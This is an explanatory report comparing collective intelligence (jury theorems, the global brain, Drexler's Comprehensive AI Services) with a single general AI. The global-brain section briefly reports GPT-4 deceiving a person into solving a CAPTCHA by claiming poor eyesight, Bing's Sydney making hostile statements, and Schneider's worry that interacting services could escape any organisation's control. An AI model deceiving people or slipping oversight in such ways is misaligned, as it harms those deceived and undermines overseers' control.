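# Whether the internet, its services and its users can form a collective intelligence greater than any single general AI

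## What the question asks and how groups can outperform their members

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group of people, machines, or both to solve problems, as distinct from the ability of any one member. Some writers on AI hold that superhuman intelligence will take this form. They expect it to belong to the network of people, sensors, databases, software services and AI systems that the internet connects, and they expect no single machine to match it. The idea has three main versions. On the global-brain view, the internet and its users work as one thinking system. Comprehensive AI Services is a forecast in which many AI systems, each doing a bounded task on request, together cover everything a general machine could do. Patchwork AGI is general ability that arises from many narrower AI agents working together, though no single agent has it.

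In each case the comparison is with a general AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning one AI system able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people do. Researchers define the term in different ways. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews existing definitions, which differ over whether economic value is the measure, whether physical tasks count, and whether the machine must think as people do or only get the same results. It quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because "systems" is plural, a thousand specialised systems could meet that definition together, and the network would then be the AGI. Comparing the two makes sense only if a general AI is one system, so this report uses the term in that sense throughout.

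Even "one system" is hard to define. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and copies that exchange messages form a group, though its members tend to make the same mistakes.

"Collective intelligence" is also used loosely. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish it from the "wisdom of crowds", in which someone averages independent judgments from people who have little contact with one another. They reserve "collective intelligence" for groups whose members interact and adjust to one another. The wider definition above covers both, but the difference matters below because contact between members improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others.

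### Three comparisons

The claim that the network will exceed a general AI can refer to three different comparisons, and people who argue for it often switch from one to another.

A network that includes an AI can hardly do worse than that same AI working alone, because its members can pass the question to the AI and repeat the answer. If the network does better, that shows only that the rest of it adds something, perhaps very little. Readers of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book Superintelligence argued about this in the comments to *SRG 4*, a post for an online reading group. One held that a team of humans with better and better narrow AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI, not the people. Both claims can be true, which makes comparing the network with the AI alone a poor test.

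A group can do worse than its best member if the others outvote it. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, two people are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If each of the three has one vote, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, almost 11 percentage points less than the AI alone. A group that includes the AI is guaranteed to do at least as well as the AI only if it knows when to defer to it.

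Another comparison is between the AI and a network of people, instruments and ordinary software that excludes it. This is the closest to what most people imagine, but the two sides are hard to separate. Language models were trained on text that the network's users wrote, and people in a supposedly AI-free group may have recently consulted a model.

The remaining comparison is an equal-budget one, in which the group and the single system can use the same amount of computation, money or tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). Without that condition, a hundred agents might beat one agent only because they have a hundred times the budget. With the same budget, the single agent could have reasoned for longer or made a hundred attempts of its own. Much of the argument over teams of AI agents is about whether their advantage comes from the larger budget.

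### What "exceeding" could mean

*Superintelligence 5*, another post from the same reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence need not be faster, but it can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It improves with more members or better organisation, and it does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel.

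EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes its definition from Bostrom's book, which requires the system's overall performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. Existing companies, governments and sciences do not qualify, however far they surpass a single person, because they are themselves current cognitive systems. Bostrom does consider the internet a candidate for meeting the definition one day.

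Corporations show that a group can be strong in one of the three forms and weak in the others. AISafety.info's introductory article *are corporations superintelligent* describes them as very strong at work that can be divided, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. It adds that no number of employees can write an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. The physics example is an untested guess about history. A commenter under the article disputes the general point, arguing that human-level minds might imitate a deeper mind if they were organised cleverly enough, and that nobody knows how far this can go.

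The reading group's host makes a stronger claim in *Superintelligence 5*, that a comparable fast system can do whatever a collective can do, and do it at least as well. The host argues that the collective has to split the task, spend resources on communication between the parts, and take longer over any single piece of work. One possible counterexample is that groups combine people with different knowledge and approaches, but the host replies that one fast system could try varied approaches at different times. That reply seems right about approaches but weaker about knowledge, because if only a warehouse clerk in another city knows a fact, a fast mind cannot work it out by thinking and needs someone to send it.

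For the cases in which a network really does meet a single system, finer yardsticks than Bostrom's are useful, and they can point in opposite directions:

- **Range of tasks.** A hospital performs more kinds of procedure than any one person in it, an example from AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of what human institutions can teach about machine intelligence. Networks tend to do well here.
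- **Quality of the best answer.** General relativity is the standard example, and on this yardstick a large membership may count for little.
- **Speed.** An employee can stop a shoplifter in seconds, but the company as a whole does its thinking, about procedures and incentives, over months or years.
- **Cost.** Price per task, or the price of a given level of accuracy.
- **Ability to act on one plan.** A group may hold the right answer and still not act on it. A commenter on the AI Impacts article notes that share prices often rise as soon as a company dismisses its chief executive: many traders had recognised the mistake, and it continued for years anyway.

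A network comes closest to being an agent in its own right when it acts on one plan. Whether a network can be an agent is a question for the discussion of the global brain.

### Cancelling errors

Pooling judgments is the best understood way for a group to outperform its members. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* defines a jury theorem as a mathematical result about the probability that a majority decides correctly between two alternatives when one of them is objectively correct. The original theorem is Condorcet's, from the eighteenth century. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is then right 78.4% of the time. Five such voters reach 83.7%, eleven reach 92.2%, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of voters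 grows.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing a group with a single AI. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is less accurate than an AI that is right 80% of the time, but a majority vote of five is more accurate. Matching an AI that is right 95% of the time takes about fifteen such voters. When members are worse than chance, voting lowers accuracy. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

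Condorcet's reasoning leads to two conclusions, that larger groups are more reliable and that very large ones are practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry calls both controversial and describes rival theorems in which some finite and possibly small group is best, or in which even an enormous group can err. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the first conclusion but reject the second because it rests on unjustified premises. They also see a tension between the theorem's two requirements, competence and independence. People become competent by reading the same textbooks, consulting the same experts and looking at the same data, and these shared sources also make them err together.

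For numerical estimates, a short formula captures the damage. Let n members each make an error with variance σ² (the average squared size of the error, if the errors average zero), and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of the group's average has n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) cross-terms of size ρσ², all divided by n². That simplifies to

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as the group grows. The first does not.

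| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| 3 | 0.33σ² | 0.40σ² | 0.67σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.19σ² | 0.55σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.109σ² | 0.505σ² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10σ² | 0.50σ² |

At ρ = 0.5, going from ten members to infinitely many lowers the variance only from 0.55σ² to 0.5σ². Averaging two independent members gives the same 0.5σ², and a single forecaster with an error variance of 0.4σ² is more accurate than the infinite crowd. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 helps far more, giving even ten members a variance of 0.37σ². The size of the internet's population is therefore weak evidence of its collective accuracy, which depends on how much its members' errors differ. The formula also leaves out any bias that everyone shares, such as a common false belief, and averaging does not reduce it.

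### Dividing the work and searching in parallel

Besides pooling votes, where many people do the same task, groups can divide different tasks among their members. AI Impacts points to specialisation and trade, for which the pencil is a familiar example. Making one takes many processes, each with skills that take a long time to learn, and no single person knows them all. Members also teach each other, which usually takes less effort than working something out alone. If one general AI can learn all the trades, the advantage of specialisation weakens but doesn't disappear, since a cheap specialist may still do its part for less.

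Parallel search depends on the ability to recognise a good answer. Suppose twenty searchers each have an independent 5% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If someone can check the solutions, one success is enough for the group. If nobody can, and the group votes, the right answer will almost certainly lose. This is why large groups have an advantage with proofs and computer programs that come with tests, but not with questions of judgment. Adding searchers also increases speed less than one might expect. The host in *Superintelligence 5* thinks ten people looking for a fact on the internet would find it only a bit sooner than one, while one person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time.

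Older experiments on people fit this picture fairly well. AI Impacts summarises a 1932 study by Shaw in which groups of four solved logical and spatial problems much more often than individuals did. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them, so part of the gain probably came from members catching each other's mistakes. In a 1924 study by Gordon, averaging a group's estimates of an object's weight gave more accurate results than individual estimates, and larger groups did better. But in Taylor and Faust's 1952 study of "twenty questions" problems, groups of four did no better than pairs, and Thorndike found in 1938 that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. AI Impacts calls its survey incomplete. Groups generally did better than individuals in these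 studies, but there is not much sign that the advantage keeps growing with size.

### Dispersed knowledge

Everything so far concerns how well members think, whereas the economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, started from what they know. He argued against central economic planning on the grounds that the facts a planner needs exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people. Much of this is what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle, which warehouse has surplus stock or which ship is about to sail half empty. Such facts go out of date quickly, and they are lost when officials compile statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality.

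Hayek concluded that the person on the spot must decide, but that person lacks the wider picture. Prices make up for this. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. Tin users then economise, makers of substitutes expand, and users of the substitutes adjust in turn. Almost none of them knows what happened or needs to, because the price gives them all the information they require. Hayek wrote that it is "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the information might have reached the same result as the market.

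That concession limits how far the argument goes against a general AI. Hayek argued that the information would not reach a central planner in time and in usable form. He did not prove that no single system could solve the problem. He also allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, and a model trained on books and papers would be expected to hold general knowledge of that kind. A planning board read statistical tables, but a machine can read millions of raw messages, which removes one of his obstacles. It would still lack facts that nobody has written down or that people have reason to keep to themselves. An AI that draws on live feeds from sensors and markets is using the network, which again raises the question of which of the three comparisons is being made.

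### A general factor for groups

General AI is supposed to be good at many things, so a fair rival should be too. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested whether groups have a general ability, using a method borrowed from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Factor analysis can express that shared tendency as a single factor, known as g, which usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation in individuals' scores. Woolley and colleagues looked for an equivalent factor, c, in groups.

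Their two studies involved 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups, and the next for 18%. The correlation between a group's c score and its checkers result was 0.52. For the average intelligence of its members, the correlation was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. In the second study, which had 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44% of the variation. A group's c score again predicted its result on the final test, an architectural design task, but its members' intelligence did not.

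Groups tended to have a higher c when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), when they took turns more equally in conversation, and when they had a larger proportion of women. The link with the proportion of women seemed to be largely explained by the eye-reading scores. Across both studies, members' average and maximum intelligence correlated only weakly with c, at 0.15 and 0.19.

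A c score compares groups with one another, not with their own best members, let alone with a machine. The data therefore do not support the common reading, shared by Cui and Yasseri, that a group is more than the sum of its members. The design may also understate the role of individual ability, because random assignment makes groups more alike. The average ability of three people drawn at random varies only about 58% as much as individual ability does, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount the criticism of g that a common factor is only one of many possible explanations for correlated scores, and this applies equally to c.

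Both studies also tested only groups of five people or fewer, so applying c to a network of millions of members, some of them machines, is a guess.

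## The global brain: the internet as one thinking system

Writers on the global brain extend the idea of a thinking group from a handful of people to the whole internet. Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics (communication and control in complex systems) at the Free University of Brussels, has promoted the idea since the 1990s. His *Conceptions of a Global Brain* uses the term as a metaphor for the network that people form together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. He holds that this network makes decisions, solves problems and discovers new ideas, and that no person, organisation or machine controls it. There is better evidence for his claim that the network can solve problems its members cannot than for his claim that it does so as one intelligence.

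### Forerunners

The idea is older than the internet. Herbert Spencer, a nineteenth-century British philosopher, compared society to a living body whose parts grow, specialise and depend on one another. He thought the comparison did not extend to the mind, because consciousness is concentrated in a small part of an animal's body but spread among all the members of a society. Others wanted a single store of all knowledge. In 1935 Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of information science, imagined a machine that would record everything as it happened and let anyone read a chosen passage on a screen from an armchair. H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain" in 1938, a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep current, and he expected it to bring peace. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, wrote of a layer of shared thought around the Earth in which humanity would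 unite spiritually. The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982.

Some of these writers relied on a coincidence between the number of people on Earth and the number of neurons in a brain. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a system can jump to a new level of organisation once it has enough parts and fast enough connections, and he noted that the brain had ten billion neurons and the Earth nearly ten billion people. Heylighen calls this analogy coarse, since the usual estimate for the brain had risen to 100 billion neurons. Even if the numbers had matched, the comparison would have explained little, because nobody had said which human activity corresponds to a neuron firing.

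### Links that strengthen with use

In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) tried to turn the brain metaphor into a design. They described the Web, then about five years old, as a huge external memory that could not learn by itself. People added pages and links on their own judgement, and no one could understand a network of millions of documents well enough to organise it. Heylighen and Bollen proposed adding abilities to the Web in stages.

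At the learning stage, the Web would copy Hebb's rule, the neuroscience principle that connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. Links would grow stronger if many users followed them and weaker if few did. Software would also suggest new links, such as a direct link from page A to page C if users often went from A to B and then to C.

At the thinking stage, programs would search the network by "spreading activation". A query gives some pages a starting value, which then flows along their links to other pages. Each newly reached page j receives

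A_j = Σ w_ij A_i,

where A_i is the activation of page i and w_ij is the strength of the link from i to j. Suppose "dog" and "pet" start at 1 each, and their links to "animal" have strengths of 0.5 and 0.4. "Animal" then receives 0.9, and the search takes in pages about animals that never mention dogs. Heylighen and Bollen's own example is an owner whose dog keeps licking a mirror. A keyword search fails if nobody has written about that habit, but activation could spread from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and so reach a page about animals that like to touch glass.

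At the last stage, called metarationality, the network would form new rules. For example, if most documented mirror-licking dogs had a certain nervous disease, it would infer that the licking is a symptom. But vets write up sick dogs more often than healthy ones, so a rule that software draws from their reports could easily be false.

### An experiment with 150 nouns

Bollen and Heylighen tested only the learning stage. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the website of a project Heylighen helped run, the experiment took place in 1995. As they describe in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (1996), they used the 150 most frequent nouns in a collection of English texts. Each noun had its own page with links to the others, and the links started with small random strengths. A visitor saw one noun and the ten nouns most strongly linked to it, chose the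 one that seemed most closely related, and moved to that noun's page to choose again.

Three rules changed the link strengths after each choice. If a visitor went from "dog" to "cat" to "mouse", the frequency rule added 1 to the links from dog to cat and from cat to mouse. The transitivity rule added 0.5 to the link from dog to mouse, although the visitor had never chosen it. The symmetry rule, used only in the second of the two runs, added 0.3 to the reverse links, from cat to dog and from mouse to cat. Transitivity and symmetry introduced new links, and visitors' choices determined which ones survived.

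Order appeared quickly. The first list for "mind" was random and included "table", "party" and "wife". After 600 choices across the whole network, "thought", "idea" and "research" headed the list. After 4,200, the list was "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view", "education", "theory", "development", "research", "change" and "problem". In the second run, the nouns settled into nine intuitive clusters, including one of words for time, such as "age", "century", "day" and "evening". For at least 6 of the 20 strongest links, the proposing rules had strengthened the link before visitors began to choose it.

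The first run also had a fault, which the researchers called the attractor effect. Visitors drifted towards one group of well-connected words, so the links there kept improving while words outside the group got little traffic and stayed badly connected. The symmetry rule reduced the problem by creating links that led back out. Position on the page mattered too, since people tend to pick what they read first, and a link with an early lead could keep extending it. The two runs began from different random strengths and still produced clusters that overlapped by 76%, which suggests that the starting order did not decide the outcome. Bollen and Heylighen caution that two runs are too few to settle this.

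The number of people is uncertain. The 1996 paper reports over 600 in each run, but *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, a later account of the same work by Bollen and Heylighen, makes clear that this is an estimate from server logs, in which a typical visit had about ten choices. The first run received 4,600 requests, or about 460 visits at ten requests each.

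Strangers who never spoke to one another had organised a network that none of them designed. This supports the claim that a network can collect dispersed knowledge with little effort, but not that it has superhuman ability. Any fluent speaker of English could have sorted the same 150 nouns into much the same groups, and the experiment did not compare the network with one person's groupings. Elango, Bollen and Nelson, in *Dynamic Linking of Smart Digital Objects Based on User Navigation Patterns*, later got a meaningful network from 150 data objects by a similar method, which extends the finding beyond single words but not to harder problems.

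Critics had objected that links based on popularity would favour conventional ideas. Bollen and Heylighen replied that mainly specialists visit specialist pages, so the popular links there would be the ones experts chose. That is plausible for a page on an obscure disease, but less so for pages that few people ever find, and the attractor effect created many of those in the first run.

### Traces and challenges

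The hypertext experiment is an example of stigmergy, in which people coordinate through traces they leave in a shared medium. Heylighen's main example is Wikipedia. Someone writes three sentences about a town, a reader adds the missing population, and another corrects the figure years later. They don't have to know each other or agree on a plan, because each can see from the article what remains to be done. In Hayek's account of markets, prices coordinate people similarly, but an article can include an argument and its sources, while a price is a single number. Like parallel search, stigmergy works only where people can tell a good contribution from a bad one. Heylighen judges Wikipedia "still far from an active, autonomous 'global brain'".

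In stigmergy, work stays in place until someone comes across it, while in what Heylighen later named challenge propagation, it moves from one participant to the next. A challenge is any problem or opportunity that gives someone a reason to act. Each person or program handles what it can and passes on the rest, until the challenge reaches someone able to finish it. Heylighen and Bollen had already sketched this idea in 1996. In their proposal, the Web would search its own contents for gaps and contradictions, find the people most likely to understand the matter, and send them the question. A thought could move from one user to the Web, on to another user, and back.

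Solving a problem then depends on routing it to the right person. If one person in 10,000 can solve it and people pass it on at random, finding a solver takes 10,000 attempts on average. If each step rules out half of the remaining candidates, about 14 steps are enough. The links that strengthen with use would matter most for this routing. In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen describes an intelligence that no single person or computer contains, and that grows as people and devices discover connections and selectively reinforce them.

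People must also be willing to answer questions. Heylighen and Bollen expected reciprocity to motivate them, with access to the network perhaps depending on giving some knowledge in return. They also noted that people can share information without losing it, unlike food or land. But an expert's time is limited, and a network that sends its hardest questions to the same few experts will soon exhaust them.

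Heylighen takes the problem of free riders, who benefit without contributing, more seriously than most writers on the global brain. He answers it partly by appealing to pressure to conform. People who communicate closely tend to adopt the majority's beliefs and rules, which leaves a cheater alone against the majority. But people who conform also make the same mistakes, so if the pressure extends to beliefs, as it does in Heylighen's account, the network becomes more cooperative but less accurate.

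### Goertzel's World Wide Brain

In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, written around 1996, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reached a similar idea by considering computing power. He argued that no existing computer came anywhere near the power of a human brain, but that all the computers on the Web together might. He thought a purpose-built machine would become outdated too quickly. If chips double in speed every eighteen months, 100,000 of the best chips are worth only 25,000 new ones after three years of construction. The Web would stay current because owners of ordinary computers replace them all the time. Each page, once it contained a running program, could act like a neuron or a small group of neurons.

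He thought that joining intelligent programs at random would no more produce a mind than wiring pieces of cortex together at random, because "one needs not only clever parts, but also clever organization". He offered a mathematical theory of mind as a guide to that organisation but conceded that no one had specifically demonstrated it. His Web mind would at first be separate from people, who would use it through their computers, but it would later absorb most people.

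Goertzel's hardware argument has not held up well. Companies did build concentrated machines, in data centres where they replace chips as better ones appear, and they train the leading AI models there rather than on the public's scattered computers. His later position makes the network and the general AI less like rivals. *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, presents his proposal that a general AI could become the "central conscious theater" of a global brain. The AI would give the network clearer goals, and the network would make the AI more intelligent. If such a system surpassed a general AI working alone, it would do so with a general AI at its centre.

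### The brain in a vat

Heylighen has also argued that a solitary superintelligence cannot arise. His 2012 paper *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analysed the prospect of AI systems that design ever better successors. Heylighen views intelligence as skill in dealing with the world. An animal or person gains this skill through rich and constant contact with its surroundings, by acting, perceiving what happens and adjusting. A program that rewrites itself in a closed box has no such contact, so it cannot learn whether its changes are improvements. He concludes that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in distributed form, as a network of people, computers and other technologies.

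For some tasks, an AI can correct its mistakes without information from the outside world. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. The rules determined who had won each game, and the program needed no other correction. The same is true of mathematics when a program can check the proofs. Medicine and politics are different because no simulation contains all the facts that would show an idea to be wrong.

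For those tasks Heylighen's premise looks right, but his conclusion also requires that a single system cannot get enough contact with the world by itself. AI systems with tools make this doubtful. An AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps and reacts to results) can search the internet, run a program, read the error message and try again. It can also use people. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) recounts in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The model came up with the plan and needed the person's vision for only a few seconds. Such a system has contact with the world, yet most of its reasoning happens in one place.

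Heylighen could reply that the search engine, the websites and the person are all parts of the intelligence. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about human beings. In 1998, Andy Clark and Chalmers proposed the extended mind hypothesis, under which a notebook can be part of the mind of someone with Alzheimer's disease who depends on it. Schneider summarises two objections: information in a notebook does not mix closely enough with the brain's own processes, and healthy people still think normally without their laptops. The second objection applies only partly to an AI, because a language model without a connection can still write a proof but cannot find out which warehouse has stock today. If everything an AI consults counts as part of the intelligence, every connected AI belongs to the global brain by definition, and the claim that only a network can become superintelligent no longer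 rules anything out.

The argument therefore works against an isolated machine but not against a single AI with good access to the world. Such an AI would still be limited by the speed of experiments, since thinking faster would not shorten a year-long drug trial. Laboratories around the world ease that limit by running trials in parallel, and they would do so whether a single AI or thousands of scientists chose the experiments.

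### One intelligence or many

In their 2011 book Group Agency, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it has representations of how things are, has goals, and can act on both in a reasonably consistent way. Consistency is hard for a group to achieve, even when every member is consistent. Suppose three reviewers must approve a drug if and only if it works and is safe.

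| | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Approve it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the group votes that the drug works, a majority votes that it is safe, and a majority votes to reject it. The group can avoid this contradiction by voting only on whether the drug works and whether it is safe, and letting those two answers decide whether to approve it. It then approves the drug against the wishes of two of its three members. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to treat a well-organised group as an agent in its own right, because its view is no longer a simple copy of its members' views.

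A company can meet these conditions, and Wikipedia meets them in part because its editors share an aim and must settle on one text for each article. The internet as a whole does not meet them, because it holds millions of contradictory pages with no procedure for reconciling them, and its users want different things. Heylighen and Bollen's proposed check for contradictions would help make the representations consistent. They admit that a single social organism would also need its users' goals and values to merge into one system, and they call the obstacles huge. In his later history of the idea, Heylighen concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism.

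This also helps show how much of "brain" is metaphor. The comparison is useful where it suggests a mechanism that someone can build and test, as Hebb's rule did for the noun network, but it misleads when people infer from it that the internet is a unified system. Bollen and Heylighen point out that a nervous system guides behaviour towards goals and corrects itself when it fails, while the Web of 1996 only stored information. Such metaphors also have political uses. Heylighen recalls the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the hands should not rise against the rest of the body.

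A network can still be highly intelligent without being an agent, if intelligence means the ability to solve problems. A market, for example, finds substitutes for tin without having any goals. However, a network without agency cannot choose one aim and direct its parts towards it, which a general AI might be able to do.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart draw on feminist scholarship and social science to argue that intelligence is social and political in people and machines alike, and that debates about AGI wrongly treat it as a technical property of a single entity. This is a strong criticism of the usual benchmark for AGI, one person's abilities, since hardly anyone does serious work without colleagues, libraries and tools. It also applies to the idea of a global brain, which still places intelligence in a single entity, though a larger one. But the objection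 is about what people should compare, and someone who accepts it still has to find out whether a given network does better than a given AI.

Global-brain writers are often vague about how the network would compare with a single general AI. In an interview with Goertzel that IEET published, Heylighen predicts solutions so good that "any individual human intelligence pales in comparison", but a single general AI could meet that standard too.

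### Schneider's megasystem

Schneider's version of the global brain does not need shared values or a conscious world mind. She sets out her argument in steps:

1. AI improves until it is "hyperintelligent". This covers both superintelligence and what she calls savant systems, which handle many subjects and are far better than people in some ways and worse in others.
2. At least one such system becomes a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
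3. People become nodes that both send information to this system and receive it.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

She holds that the first and third steps are already true. She is unsure of the second, partly because governments may run systems that outsiders cannot see, but in a paper she finished in January 2025 she expected it to come true within five to ten years. Present language models already pass her threshold for hyperintelligence, so reaching it would not show that a network exceeds a general AI. The fourth step is also open to doubt. A driver whose car triggers a sensor at a traffic light, and who then obeys the light, exchanges information with the traffic system in both directions, but few people would call the driver part of it.

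Schneider's account of how such a system could form is more persuasive. A company like Google profits from linking its search, email, maps and documents, and more general AI models make the links work better. The result is a "megasystem" of services that share data and adjust to one another. She calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it, and autonomous if it has come to set and pursue its own goals. Services from rival companies also interact, and could combine into a system that nobody designed or owns. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model presents separate, bounded services as an alternative to one powerful agent, but Schneider fears that separate services could together come to act like such an agent.

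Schneider draws the "megasystem control problem" from this. Companies test and correct their own products, as Microsoft did in 2023 after its Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, made hostile and erratic statements. That work does not cover what happens when many products interact, and Schneider compares it to studying one bird to explain how a flock moves. No company or government has authority over all the products.

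Her experimental evidence is weaker than her argument. She cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage over the other team. The agents found strategies that nobody had taught them, but OpenAI had trained them together in a closed game with a clear reward. Commercial services have different owners and limited access to each other's data, so the game provides little evidence about whether they would merge. Open networks where agents post messages to each other are a closer test.

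She also expects people to lose some freedom of action by becoming parts of a larger whole, as cells do in a body. She thinks social media already shape what users attend to and believe. Heylighen, by contrast, expects a more organic society to give individuals more freedom.

Schneider's "network identification problem" makes the global brain harder to study. One app can pass data to several AI networks, each of which uses it differently, and some of those networks may be secret. Neither users nor specialists can then say where a system begins and ends, or how many systems a person belongs to. Comparing the global brain with a single AI is also hard, because nobody could be sure the AI was outside it.

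## Comprehensive AI Services: general ability without a general agent

Global-brain writers expect new abilities to appear in the network but seldom explain how it would acquire an ability that none of its parts has. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a mechanism in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that ordinary research and development can produce general ability once software does most of that work. He wrote the report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, largely in response to AI safety researchers who pictured advanced AI as one powerful agent pursuing a goal. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

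The bounded services in this model can work for people or for other programs, and they have no standing goals of their own. In translation, one of Drexler's main examples, a system may use extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate better, but its job ends with each text.

Drexler claims that a collection of AI services could do everything people might want from a general agent, which would then be one optional product among many. He does not claim that the collection would outperform the agent. His claim is more modest than what the global-brain writers predict, and easier to check against events.

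### Where the generality comes from

Drexler assumes that progress in AI will let software take over human tasks one at a time. Those tasks include AI research, so software will eventually take over the parts of it that people still do, and automating each part will speed up the automation of the next. When he wrote, programs could already search for good training settings, better learning algorithms and new network designs, though people had to define the range of options.

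How much work stays with people matters a great deal. If software does a share p of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/[(1 − p) + p/s].

If 90% of research work goes a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about nine times faster, because the remaining 10% now takes up most of the time. Drexler expected fundamental ideas to depend on human insight for some time, and thought partial automation could still speed up progress greatly. These two views are compatible, but he also foresaw a pace with no obvious limit, which would require people to drop out of the research loop almost completely.

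Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, which faster research does not produce by itself. People develop new abilities inside their own heads, but a general machine need not rewrite itself, because a program can build another program without changing itself. If a collection of services includes one that makes new services, the collection is general by this definition, even if no single service in it is.

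The idea of general ability without a general agent depends on distinguishing learning from competence, though people often use "intelligent" for both. They call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve those problems. Software companies routinely separate learning from competence by training a system and then distributing copies that no longer learn.

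The stock also needs a way to find the right service for each request. Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. Software could describe each task and each service by a list of numbers, a vector, and measure how closely the two point in the same direction:

similarity = (t · s)/(|t||s|),

where t is the vector for the task and s is the vector for the service. As a toy example, let the three numbers stand for image work, plants and language. A request to identify a plant disease from a photograph might be (0.8, 0.6, 0). A plant identifier at (0.6, 0.8, 0) then has a similarity of 0.96, a face recogniser at (1, 0, 0) has 0.8, and a translator at (0, 0, 1) has 0. Real systems learn vectors with up to thousands of numbers, which need not have such neat meanings. The online retailer Alibaba already used this kind of search to recommend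 products at a scale of billions of items and customers, which Drexler takes as a sign that it could work for services too. A close match is only a candidate, though. The plant identifier might fail on photographs taken at dusk, and only a test would reveal it.

If no existing service is close enough to handle a request, a broader service can train a new one, using data and computing time. That service is backed by a slower, more resource-intensive layer that searches for new designs and training methods. Together, the services can in principle cover any task, but an unfamiliar one has to wait until a suitable service is developed.

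### One new task, step by step

Suppose an association of wine growers wants a service that recognises a new vine disease from phone photographs. The stages follow Drexler's account of development, though the example is not his.

| Stage | What software can do | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Ask the growers what they need and propose options | Decide which mistakes matter most |
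| Data | Collect existing photographs and work out which are missing | Photograph leaves and confirm the disease in a laboratory |
| Training | Adapt the plant identifier and compare versions | Nothing essential |
| Testing | Try the service on new photographs, while a rival program looks for cases that fool it | Decide whether to release it |
| Deployment | Diagnose, pool reports of errors and train the next version | Decide what to do with infected vines |

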